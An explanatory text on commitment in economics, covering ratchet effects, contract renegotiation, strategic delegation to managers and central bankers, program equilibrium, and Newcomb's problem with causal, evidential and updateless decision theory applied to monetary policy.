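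The firm does best by asking everyone for 7 units in year 1 and offering the choice only in year 2. It then earns an average of 8.5 over the two years, compared with 9 if it could commit to offering the choice in both years. Nobody benefits from the firm's loss, since an able worker gains 4 either way.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods, without knowing how efficient the firm is. If the regulator could commit, it would offer the same terms twice, and under standard assumptions firms of different efficiency would choose different costs. Laffont and Tirole proved that, without commitment, no first-period terms can make every type of firm reveal its efficiency if efficiency can take any value in a range.

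In Laffont and Tirole's proof, a firm considers pretending to be slightly less efficient than it is. This costs it almost nothing in the first period, because its profit changes little near its best choice. But in the second period, the regulator pays it as if its costs were higher, and the firm keeps the difference. Laffont and Tirole think regulators often can't commit, since one administration can't bind the next.

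The ratchet effect can influence pay even when it does not prevent good performance. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied a central planner who pays a factory a bonus for each unit above a quota and can revise the terms after a year. The planner may benefit from setting a higher bonus than would be best if there were only one year, so that a productive factory will reveal itself.

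Competition for workers should weaken the ratchet effect, because a rival employer may offer an able worker more if her own firm cuts her pay. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested this in a laboratory experiment where workers had private information and dealt with firms over several periods. Competition nearly eliminated ratchet effects, which were substantial without it. This suggests that the effect is most serious for people who can't easily leave, such as the managers of a regulated utility.

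An employer with many workers may also have more reason to keep its word. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), if the employer changes the terms for a worker who has revealed her ability, the other workers see this and reveal nothing more. If everyone is patient enough, either no worker ever reveals her ability or they all do, one after another. The employer rewards each worker well when she reveals her ability, but the reward shrinks over time.

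### Changes that both sides want

A two-year contract that offered the same choice in both years would solve the problem of the firm with able and ordinary workers. In year 2 the firm would want to cut an able worker's pay, but she could refuse. No change would benefit both of them, because each kind of worker already makes the number of units that creates the most value net of effort. Economists call a contract *renegotiation-proof* if the parties will never both want to change it at the same time.

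Many useful contracts are not renegotiation-proof. They contain terms that are wasteful in themselves but discourage someone from lying or slacking. Once that danger has passed, both parties would prefer to drop those terms.

Suppose a salesman has a 50% chance of winning an order if he works and no chance if he doesn't. He dislikes risk, and his satisfaction is the square root of his pay, minus 1 if he works. The firm promises him 36 if he wins the order and 16 if he doesn't. If he works, his average satisfaction is (6 + 4)/2 − 1 = 4. If he stays at home, it is also 4, so he is just willing to work. The order is worth 60 to the firm, so when he works the firm expects to receive 30 and pay him 26, leaving a profit of 4.

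After he has visited the customer but before he and the firm hear the answer, the bonus can no longer affect his effort and only exposes him to risk. A guaranteed payment of 25 would satisfy him as much as the gamble and would save the firm 1 on average, so both would gain if he accepted a guaranteed 25.5 instead. But if he expects the firm to make this offer whether or not he has worked, he will stay at home, and the firm will lose money by hiring him.

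This differs from a government's surprise tax on factories, because nobody acts without the other party's consent. The salesman and the firm both benefit from the change when they make it, but because they are free to make it, they lose the 4 they could have divided at the outset. They would both agree to give up that freedom when they signed if they could share the gain.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, proved that when the firm can propose new terms at this stage, it can't make the agent certain to work hard. He can't be certain to slack off either, because if the firm were sure that the salesman had stayed at home, it would not offer him 25 to replace a contract that was going to pay him 16. In equilibrium he therefore randomizes between working and slacking off, and the contract lets him choose between safe and risky pay after he has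 done one or the other.

The result depends on who proposes the change. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma and Matthews reached the opposite conclusion for cases where the agent makes the offer. One possible reason is that an employer may be suspicious of a salesman who asks to swap his bonus for a fixed wage. If the employer would refuse the request, the original contract still motivates him.

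The same difficulty arises in insurance contracts that rely on waste to keep people honest. Suppose a company insures against bad business conditions that only it can observe. The contract can require the company to employ too few people whenever it makes a claim, so that lying is not worthwhile when business is good. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* analyzes a two-period contract of this kind. The company's hiring in the first period reveals its true situation to the insurer, and both can then gain by cancelling the cut in employment planned for the second period. But a company with good business that foresees this has more reason to make a false claim.

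A written contract may not help Coase's monopolist much either. Suppose she signs a contract with a buyer that fixes the price at 0.5 in both periods. If he values the good at 0.4, they will both want to replace the contract in period 2 and trade at a lower price. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, studies sellers and buyers who can sign long-term contracts but can't commit to not renegotiating them. The outcome under the best such contract is closely related to the outcome in Coase's problem with no commitment. The refund guarantee is harder to undo because the seller owes the refunds to earlier buyers, who would not agree to give them up.

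### Rules for a designer who will use what she learns

*Mechanism design* is the study of how to choose rules, such as those of an auction or a pay scheme, for people with private information. When the designer can commit to the rules, the *revelation principle* lets her consider only rules that ask people for their private information and make it best for them to tell the truth. Such rules can achieve whatever any other rules can.

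The revelation principle fails if the designer can't commit, because she may use an honest answer against the person who gave it. An able worker who admitted her ability in year 1 would face worse terms in year 2. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) offers a replacement, in which a mechanism specifies what the designer will learn as well as what people will get. It is as if a mediator heard everyone's honest reports but passed on only part of what they contain. In the example of the able and ordinary workers, the firm learns nothing under the best mechanism for year 1, because both kinds make 7 units.

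As usual, people must be willing to take part and to report truthfully. Doval and Skreta add the condition that the designer must want to carry out each later step, given what she has learned by then. With this condition, one can search for the best mechanism directly instead of solving for every possible equilibrium.

In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) apply the method to Coase's monopolist. They show that her problem is formally related to that of a person whose later selves want different things, and they use the solution of one to solve the other. The seller has to choose a plan while treating her own later choices as beyond her control, much like Strotz's planner, who knows that her tastes will change.

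Recent work looks for ways of selling that make up for a lack of commitment. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a seller with many goods and a single buyer. Suppose each good is independently worth 1 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. If the seller bargains over each good separately and can change prices very often, she gets only about 1 for each.

But a bundle of 1,000 such goods is worth about 2,000 to almost any buyer, with a typical variation of only about 32. If the buyer expects to get the goods for about 1,000 later, the seller can predict how much he would gain from that deal and so how much he will pay to avoid waiting for it. She can then offer the whole bundle immediately for slightly more than she would otherwise earn, and he will probably accept. Whitmeyer uses offers of this kind to show that no equilibrium can leave her revenue far below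 2 per good if the number of goods is large relative to the buyer's patience. If she can revise her offers extremely often relative to the number of goods, her revenue falls back to about 1 per good.

*Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) examines a broker that sells data to producers. If the broker can offer only simple contracts, it earns almost as much as it would with full commitment in some equilibria and much less in others. If it can offer a complete menu of data and prices, it earns the full-commitment amount immediately, however patient everyone is. Each kind of producer picks its own item from the menu in the first period, so the broker's inability to commit to later prices has no effect.

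## Managers and central bankers with chosen aims: strategic delegation

Coase's monopolist earns less because she can't trust herself to keep the price at 0.5. She could hand the pricing to a manager who would rather lose a sale than give a discount. Nobody would have to hold him to a promise, because he wants to keep the price up. This is *strategic delegation*, in which a player gains by appointing an agent whose aims differ from her own, because other players react to what they expect the agent to do. In *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) explain that a player who sets an agent's incentives changes her own best responses, and so can move the other players' strategies in the direction she wants.

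### A bonus for sales

John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) developed closely related models. Suppose two firms choose their outputs at the same time, and price minus cost is 1 minus total output. If the owners choose the outputs themselves, each firm produces 1/3 and earns a profit of 1/9, or about 0.111.

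Now owner 1 hires a manager and rewards him for the firm's profit plus a bonus of k for every unit sold. (She can scale the whole package down so that it costs no more than an ordinary salary.) The manager maximizes

(1 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁ + k · q₁

The manager's best output is (1 + k − q₂)/2, which is k/2 more than the owner would choose against the same rival output. Firm 2 knows about the bonus and still maximizes profit, so it produces (1 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when q₁ = (1 + 2k)/3 and q₂ = (1 − k)/3. Firm 1's profit is then (1 − k)(1 + 2k)/9, which is largest at k = 1/4. If both owners can offer bonuses, each chooses k = 1/5 in equilibrium.

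| | Outputs (firm 1, firm 2) | Profits (firm 1, firm 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.111, 0.111 |
| Only firm 1 pays a bonus | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.0625 |
| Both firms pay a bonus | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.08, 0.08 |

If only one owner pays a bonus, she gets the Stackelberg leader's profit, although the firms still move at the same time. Like that leader, she would then prefer to produce less (0.375, for a profit of about 0.141), and she benefits because the manager would refuse. But when both owners hire such managers, each earns less than if neither could. The mathematics is the same as for the two governments that subsidized their exporters, with the bonus in place of the subsidy.

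As with the subsidies, the result reverses when firms compete on price. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Owners who set their own prices charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. Owners who delegate pricing want managers who are less keen to sell than they are. In equilibrium, each owner deducts about 0.09 from the manager's performance measure for every unit sold, which raises prices to 0.727 and each firm's profit to 0.463. Sklivas concludes that delegation moves quantity competitors towards perfect competition and price competitors towards collusion.

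Real owners have many other reasons to reward sales, so a sales bonus alone is not evidence for the theory. When Bloomfield began a dissertation on the subject at the University of Chicago, no study had shown that firms use revenue-based pay to influence their competitors.

### Owners who did not want the bonus

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in a version of this duopoly with quantities scaled up by 60. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added the equilibrium sales bonus. Both managers saw the contracts and then chose their outputs. In theory, each owner would earn 400 if neither offered the bonus. If only one offered it, she would earn about 450 and her rival 260, and if both did, each would earn 290.

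The owners chose the bonus only 18% of the time when the same two firms met throughout. When the experimenters re-matched the firms every year, the figure was 16% or 27%, depending on how often managers set output. A wish to cooperate probably explains some of this. But cooperation with strangers declines over time in most experiments of this kind, and in one of the versions with changing rivals, no owner chose the bonus in the last five of the fifteen years.

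The managers' behavior explains more. In theory, an aggressive agent helps its owner because the opponent gives way, so a manager without a bonus should have cut output to 16 when facing a rival with one. An earlier version of the paper, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), shows that these managers produced 21 to 23 units on average. As a result, in the markets with fixed pairs, an owner who was the only one to pay a bonus earned just 293 on average. Given how managers behaved, an owner did better without the bonus whatever the other owner chose. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers were willing to lose money to avoid falling behind a rival.

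### A central banker who dislikes inflation

In the inflation example, discretion led to 2% inflation and no fall in unemployment. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People would then expect less inflation, because they would know that she is less willing to create surprise inflation. But she would also do less about unemployment when something unexpected happens.

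To see both effects, add a shock e to the example. After people have formed their expectations, the shock either raises or lowers unemployment by 2 points, with equal chance, and the bank sees it before acting. Society's loss is

π² + (2 + e − (π − πᵉ))²

Let the banker give the first term w times as much weight as society does. In equilibrium she chooses

π = 2/w + e/(1 + w)

The first part is the inflation bias and the second is her response to the shock. A larger w shrinks both.

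| Central banker | Average inflation | Unemployment, compared with natural rate | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's aims | 2% | 1 point above or below | 10 |
| Gives inflation three times the weight | 0.67% | 1.5 points above or below | 6.94 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 2 points above or below | 8 |
| Shares society's aims, but pays a penalty for inflation | 0% | 1 point above or below | 6 |

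The best weight in this example is a little above 3. With larger shocks it would be lower, because responding to them would matter more. Rogoff proved that the best weight is larger than society's own but finite.

The last row comes from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995), which showed that a suitable contract avoids the trade-off. The government appoints someone who shares society's aims and ties her pay to inflation. In the example, it deducts the equivalent of 4 units of loss for each percentage point of inflation. When people expect zero inflation, this exactly cancels the average benefit of a small surprise. Since the deduction per point is the same in good times and bad, it does not distort her response to shocks. She lets inflation rise to 1% after a bad shock and fall to −1% after a good one, as the best binding rule requires.

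A government may find it hard to pay a central banker this way. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, suggested assigning the bank an inflation target, which is much easier to implement. Because of the inflation bias, a banker in the example who shares society's dislike of unemployment would need a target of −2% to produce average inflation of zero, so she would usually miss the target. The contract has an advantage if the government is unsure of the banker's preferences. According to *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, both methods can remove the inflation bias, but this uncertainty makes inflation vary considerably more under a target.

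New Zealand came closest to a performance contract, with set procedures for choosing short-run targets and holding the central bank to account. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, cautioned that the system had not yet faced a real test.

McCallum objected that such a contract only moves the problem from the bank to the government, which has to enforce it. Once people expect zero inflation, a government in the original example could waive the penalty, let the bank create surprise inflation and cut society's loss from 4 to 2. If people foresee this, the contract has no effect. Similarly, the owner in the duopoly would like to privately change her manager's instructions after firm 2 has settled on an output of 0.25.

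### Secret instructions

If firm 2 can't see the manager's contract, its output can depend only on its guess about the bonus. If it expects the aggressive contract and makes 0.25, owner 1 does best to write a different contract that gets her manager to make 0.375. Firm 2 can work this out too. The only outputs at which neither owner wants to change her contract are 1/3 and 1/3, so delegation achieves nothing.

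Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this argument, showing that if the contract is secret, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegation as without it. This is a serious problem for the theory because outsiders rarely see the contracts that people sign with their managers, lawyers and sales staff, and even a published contract might have a secret amendment.

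The result assumes that everyone knows some contract would make the agent act exactly as the principal would. Katz thinks this condition usually fails. For example, an owner may have to pay a salesman commission to make him work at all. Competitors can guess that he is on commission without seeing his contract, so they expect him to sell hard. The owner meant the commission only to motivate him, but it also commits the firm to selling hard.

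Hidden delegation can also matter in games with more than one Nash equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which two players divide 6 dollars. A proposer offers the responder either 1 or 5 and keeps the rest, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who acts for himself would accept 1, so the proposer offers 1. The responder's threat to refuse 1 is a Nash equilibrium strategy, but it is no more credible than the incumbent's threat to fight.

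Now suppose the responder can hire an agent for less than 4 in total. Under a "tough" contract, the agent gets her fee only if she refuses an offer of 1 or accepts an offer of 5. Under a "weak" contract, she gets it for accepting either offer. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and gets an offer of 5.

Suppose instead that the proposer can see that he is facing an agent but not what her contract says. Offering 1 leaves him with 5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering 5 leaves him with 1 for certain. He therefore makes the low offer only if he thinks the contract is at least 20% likely to be weak. In one kind of equilibrium, he would think this if he saw an agent, so the responder doesn't hire one. In another, the responder hires a tough agent and the proposer offers 5.

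Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the second kind is reasonable. The responder has no reason to pay a weak agent to accept the same low offer he would have accepted himself, so the proposer should conclude that any agent he meets is probably tough. They prove a similar result for a broad class of games in which players move in turn and only one side can delegate. This result doesn't restore the effect of the sales bonus in the duopoly, where the outputs of 1/3 are the only Nash equilibrium.

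Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found cases in which hidden delegation helps. They show that the benefit depends on whether the agent receives instructions or incentives, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to observe the delegation. The chance of observation can matter a lot. Suppose hiring the agent costs 1 and the proposer has an even chance of seeing her contract. Even if the proposer always offered 1 when he couldn't see it, a tough contract would be worth ½ × 5 − 1 = 1.5 to the responder, more than the 1 he gets without an agent. A proposer who can't see the contract should therefore expect it to be tough and offer 5.

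Delegating to a tough agent doesn't help the responder if the two can rewrite their contract when an offer of 1 arrives, just as the incumbent could pay to cancel its contract with an outsider. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the two can't renegotiate. It seems that delegation can work with some secrecy, but not when the contract is easy to renegotiate.

### How people treat a delegate

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an experiment with a similar bargaining game and found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, although they weren't using the delegate to commit themselves. In *Delegated Trust*, Fershtman (2007) suggests that people may accept a low offer more readily from a third party, or may not want to punish the delegate by refusing it.

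Responders who used a delegate with an unobserved contract got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, by contrast, the proposer takes an agent whose contract he can't see as a sign of toughness. The experiment didn't test their exact game, but it suggests that real bargainers don't automatically make that inference.

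People may also pretend to delegate. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could tell responders that a third party had chosen the offer, and responders could not check. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves and blamed the third party.

A delegate can change the outcome simply by having nothing at stake. Fershtman gave one student 100 points, and she could send any part of them to a second student. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent. Then either the second student or an agent paid a fixed fee decided how much to send back.

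| | Points sent | Points returned | First student's final points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second student decides | 51 | 49 | 98 |
| Neutral agent decides | 64 | 112.5 | 148.5 |

The agents returned significantly more than the second students did. The amounts sent did not differ significantly, so first students did not clearly trust the agents more, even though they should have. There were only 10 games without an agent and 15 with a neutral one. Telling an agent that he represented one of the students did not make him favor that student.

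### A conscience that others can see

A person's own preferences can serve the same purpose as a delegate. In 1987 the economist Robert Frank asked whether a purely selfish person would choose to have a conscience if he could. A conscience costs him money whenever he could cheat without being caught. But if other people can tell that he has one, they will trust him with opportunities they would never offer a cheat.

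Suppose people pair up for joint projects. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. A cheat with an honest partner gets 6, and the honest partner gets nothing. If nobody can tell who is honest, a cheat gets 2 more than an honest person would with either kind of partner. People copy whoever is doing well, so honest people eventually disappear. If everyone can tell at a glance, honest people work only with each other and get 4, while cheats have to work with other cheats and get 2.

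Now suppose it costs 1 to find out whether a possible partner is honest. An honest person who checks ends up with 3. One who doesn't check gets, on average, 4 times the fraction of the population that is honest, so checking is worthwhile only if that fraction is below three quarters. Above that level, nobody checks and cheats prosper. Below it, honest people check, and cheats have to work with each other. The population therefore settles at about three quarters honest. Frank likewise concluded that honest and dishonest people can coexist when honesty can be detected only imperfectly or at a cost.

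An honest partner doesn't want to cheat, so he never has to overcome the temptation that would lead a selfish person to break a promise. An outside observer sees him give up 2 each time, but he benefited earlier, when his partner agreed to work with him.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general question in 2007, using a model in which people act on their preferences but evolution rewards only material payoffs. If people can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as in Katz's result about secret contracts. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, because otherwise a new type could spread by cooperating with its own kind and behaving like the existing population toward everyone else.

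This result differs from the duopoly, where visible bonuses made both firms worse off, because Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow any preferences, including a wish to hold back only when the other person has the same wish. If evolution could only change how much owners care about sales, they would end up earning 0.08 each, as they do with bonuses.

For outcomes in which players don't randomize, these conclusions mostly still hold when people can almost always, or almost never, see each other's preferences. The main exception is that even a tiny chance of seeing preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden.

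### Programs that read each other

A computer program can be a delegate whose instructions others can read. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that each player submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. He called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

In the duopoly, each owner could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, make 1/4. Otherwise, make 1/3." If both owners submit it, each firm makes 1/4, half of a monopolist's output, and earns 0.125. An owner who submits anything else can earn at most 0.111, because the other firm then makes 1/3. Both firms therefore earn as much as the lone owner who paid a sales bonus, and neither has to yield to the other.

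Comparing the texts avoids a regress in which each program runs the other to predict its move, which requires running itself, and so on. But the comparison is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if one has an extra space. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile design. In a game where each player either cooperates or defects, his program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The chain of simulations eventually stops, because one of the programs cooperates without running another simulation.

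Commitments that depend on each other can be circular. If each of two shops promises to charge $1 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a delegate with irreversible instructions as one kind of commitment device and considers devices whose effect depends on the other player's device. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed how to design a set of devices for two players that avoids this circularity. With these devices, the players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each at least as much as they could guarantee on their own. Each player can still choose to play the ordinary game instead.

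Szentes (2009), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, extended the idea to many principals and agents with private information, where a principal's contract can depend on the contracts that other principals offer. He required the contracts to be expressible in a formal language and found that they may need to leave some decisions open, limiting what a principal can do without always fixing a single action.

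Conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but they also make so many outcomes equilibria that we can't use the theory to predict which will occur. In the duopoly, two programs that always produce 1/3 are also in equilibrium. So are programs that divide the monopoly profit very unequally, each of which floods the market if the other's text is not exactly as agreed. The owners would still have to agree on which pair to use, and neither could be free to replace her program after the other had read it. An owner who could would switch to an output of 0.375 and earn 0.141.

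## Newcomb's problem and economic policy: prediction without commitment

Unlike an owner who has submitted a program, the player in Newcomb's problem is not bound to a choice. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. She can still take the open box, which holds $1,000, as well. In the 1980s, several writers noticed that a government without a binding rule is in much the same position.

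### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) published it. In Nozick's version, the predictor has often been right about you and people like you, and has never been wrong about you as far as you know.

In *evidential decision theory*, the player treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes one box can expect $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect $11,000. Under this theory, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

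Under *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by its effects, the probability m of a full box is the same for both choices. Taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Both theories maximize expected utility, but they disagree about whether the probabilities may vary with the act. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) trace the apparent conflict to this disagreement. The two recommendations assume different statistical links between the choice and the prediction, so they apply to different games.

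Causal theorists often compare Newcomb's problem with medical cases. Suppose that a gene causes both migraines and a liking for aniseed, which is itself harmless. Avoiding aniseed would be evidence that someone lacks the gene, but it would not prevent migraines. Giving up the $1,000 looks like the same mistake as avoiding aniseed to prevent migraines. People who would take one box can reply that the gene causes migraines however carefully someone reasons about aniseed, whereas the predictor succeeds by foreseeing where that person's reasoning will lead.

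Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dispute can arise without a superhuman predictor, whenever two people who think alike face a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two people in separate rooms can each take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Each gains $1,000 by taking the money, whatever the other does. But if they are certain to make the same choice, both will be far richer by leaving it.

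### Choosing the whole policy

Wei Dai treated the agent in such problems as a computer program that knows its own code. The predictor runs a copy of this program, or something that always gives the same output, and other programs may do so too. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai counts what all these programs then do among the "logical consequences" of the agent's choice, even if some of them ran years ago.

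McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in symbols. Let f be a policy, here a map from inputs to outputs. Let E be a complete history of everything the agent cares about, and let U(E) be its utility. M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent followed f. The value of the policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all histories E

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value. When it receives an input X, it takes the action that f* assigns to X. It uses X only to look up that action and does not update the probabilities it used to choose f*.

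Dai's first version of UDT evaluated the output for each input separately, which can leave an agent with a poor policy. Suppose an agent sees a red or a green light, and a predictor works out what it would do under the other color. The agent gets 2 if it would press B under both lights, 1 if it would press A under both, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press A under green, pressing A under red is worth 1 and pressing B is worth nothing, so it can settle on A. The same can happen to a forgetful player when game theorists model each of its two choices as made by a separate agent. An agent using Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, compares whole policies and presses B.

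M is the difficult part, because the agent has to work out what would follow if its own program gave an output that it may never give. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities, and described uncertainty about logical facts as an open problem.

### Paying for the other side of the coin

In Counterfactual Mugging, the predictor asks for $100 on heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 only to someone who would have paid. In Harsanyi's terms, the player has a heads type and a tails type. Let s be 1 if her policy is to pay and 0 if it is to refuse. With a perfect predictor, the policy is worth

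½ · (−100s) + ½ · (10,000s) = 4,950s

Harsanyi's theorem does not apply, because the tails type has no action to choose and its payoff depends entirely on the heads type's action. If the heads type considers only its own term, −100s, it refuses.

Unlike firm 2 with its published output rule, the mugged player is free to refuse to pay. The predictor does not have to be very accurate for paying to be the better policy. If it is right with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

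Evidential decision theory agrees with UDT in Newcomb's problem but not here. Once the player has seen heads, she assigns zero probability to receiving the $10,000, so paying is not evidence of anything good. The two theories also disagree in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent, for the same reason.

| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
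| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Counterfactual Mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Causal and evidential decision theory are sure to agree on the best policy for Newcomb's problem only if the player chooses it before the predictor collects its evidence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the predictor worked from the player's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner would want to take both boxes no matter how early in life she chose her policy. When they call taking one box ex ante optimal, they mean that it is best in the evidential sense, given what the policy indicates about the prediction.

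### The central bank's closed box

In 1982 Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter argued that a government faces Newcomb's problem if people have *rational expectations*, meaning that they forecast policy as well as their information allows. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Broome's government decides whether to expand the money supply, and it ranks its four possible outcomes in the same order as the player in Newcomb's problem ranks the corresponding outcomes.

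| | Newcomb's problem | Monetary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Predictor foresees one box, player takes both: $1,001,000 | Public expects no expansion, government expands: more employment |
| Second | Predictor foresees one box, player takes one: $1,000,000 | Public expects no expansion, government does not expand: no change |
| Third | Predictor foresees both, player takes both: $1,000 | Public expects expansion, government expands: inflation |
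| Worst | Predictor foresees both, player takes one: $0 | Public expects expansion, government does not expand: recession |

Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. But if the public always forecasts correctly, only two outcomes are possible: the government expands and the public expects it, or the government doesn't expand and the public expects that. The government prefers the second.

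To a game theorist, the player does badly because she has too many options. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos 1996) compares her to other people who suffer from having an extra attractive choice. If the closed box were her only option, the predictor would always fill it. Because she can also take the $1,000 in the open box, the predictor expects her to take both and leaves the closed box empty, so she ends up with only $1,000.

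Geanakoplos treats an older puzzle the same way. An executioner wants to surprise a prisoner as much as possible and has two possible days for the execution. If the executioner could commit to choosing the day by coin toss, the prisoner would not know on the first morning whether he would die that day. Without that commitment, the executioner will not wait, because no surprise would be left by the second day. The prisoner can work this out, so he expects to die on the first day. Since the executioner cares about what the prisoner believes, Geanakoplos uses "psychological games", in which payoffs can depend on beliefs as well as actions.

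A small change makes Newcomb's problem an ordinary game of commitment. Suppose the player thinks there is a probability p that the predictor will see her choice before she opens the closed box, and can then fill or empty the box to match. Otherwise the original contents stay. Leaving the open box costs her $1,000 and gains her p × $1,000,000 on average, so she should take only the closed box if p is at least 0.1%. A predictor that knows p can be right every time without any special insight, by filling the box at the start if p is above this threshold and leaving it empty if p is below.

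Some policies work like this. Investors who can still move their money after a budget speech are like a predictor that can still change what is in the box. But the new game is easier than the original problem, because taking one box causally affects what the box contains. If p is zero, causal and evidential theorists disagree just as before.

### How the public makes its forecast

Newcomb's predictor foresees what a particular player will do, whereas the public may know only what would tempt any central bank with a short horizon. According to Money and Banking, that temptation gives the public little reason to believe a bare promise of stable prices. If the public knows only this, a governor who privately resolves to keep inflation at zero gets no benefit from her resolve.

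Writing on Econlib in 2016, the economist Scott Sumner thought Newcomb's problem was underspecified for a similar reason. If the predictor worked from his genes, he would take both boxes and hope to be a rare exception. If the predictor could read his mind, he would try to bind himself in advance, perhaps by asking God to send him to hell if he took both.

UDT can accommodate either kind of forecast, because M includes how strongly the prediction depends on the policy. In the inflation example, the central bank's losses in Broome's four outcomes were 2, 4, 8 and 16, from best to worst. Suppose the bank must act before it knows what people expect, and they correctly foresee its choice with probability r. Its expected losses are then

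Restraint: 4r + 16(1 − r)

Expansion: 8r + 2(1 − r)

Restraint is better only if r is above 7/9, or about 78%. In Newcomb's problem the threshold was 50.05%, because the closed box can hold a thousand times as much as the open one. A central bank's stakes are less unequal, so the public has to predict much more accurately for restraint to be better. If people would expect inflation from any bank, however it makes decisions, a bank following UDT would also inflate.

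A central bank can usually see roughly what people expect from surveys, wage settlements and bond prices, so its position is more like the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Once the bank sees that people expect low inflation, evidential reasoning gives it no more reason for restraint than causal reasoning does. UDT still prescribes restraint, provided that people expect low inflation *because* they foresaw that the bank would not take advantage of that expectation.

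Sumner's post responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had suggested that financial markets are real-life predictors of this kind. If markets predict a central bank's decisions well enough, a rise in interest rates today may have moved prices several years ago. Sumner agrees that monetary policy often takes effect before it happens. But he notes that markets are noisy and respond to much else, such as company profits, and that central banks also watch the markets. A fall in share prices already reflects the rescue that investors expect, so the bank has to do more than they expect to reverse it.

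He also thinks the comparison leaves out the fact that a central bank has to play again. A player who will face the predictor repeatedly should take one box each time to protect her reputation, which is the same reason Barro and Gordon gave for keeping a promise. Sumner would take both boxes in a single game against a predictor that was 99.999% accurate, yet he wants central banks to adopt lasting rules that lead markets to expect success.

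### A bank that takes both boxes

A causal reasoner can therefore strongly support rules. Suppose a bank that would take both boxes can ask for a law against inflation before people sign this year's wage contracts. The law will change what people expect, so the bank asks for it. Later it obeys, because the harm from breaking the law would outweigh the benefit of surprise inflation. But if the law lapsed just after people had signed, the bank would inflate at once.

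Using the losses from the inflation example, and leaving reputation aside, the results are:

| | No law | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Bank takes both boxes | 8 | 4 |
| Bank follows UDT, and the public can tell | 4 | 4 |
| Bank follows UDT, but the public expects 2% inflation from any bank | 8 | 4 |

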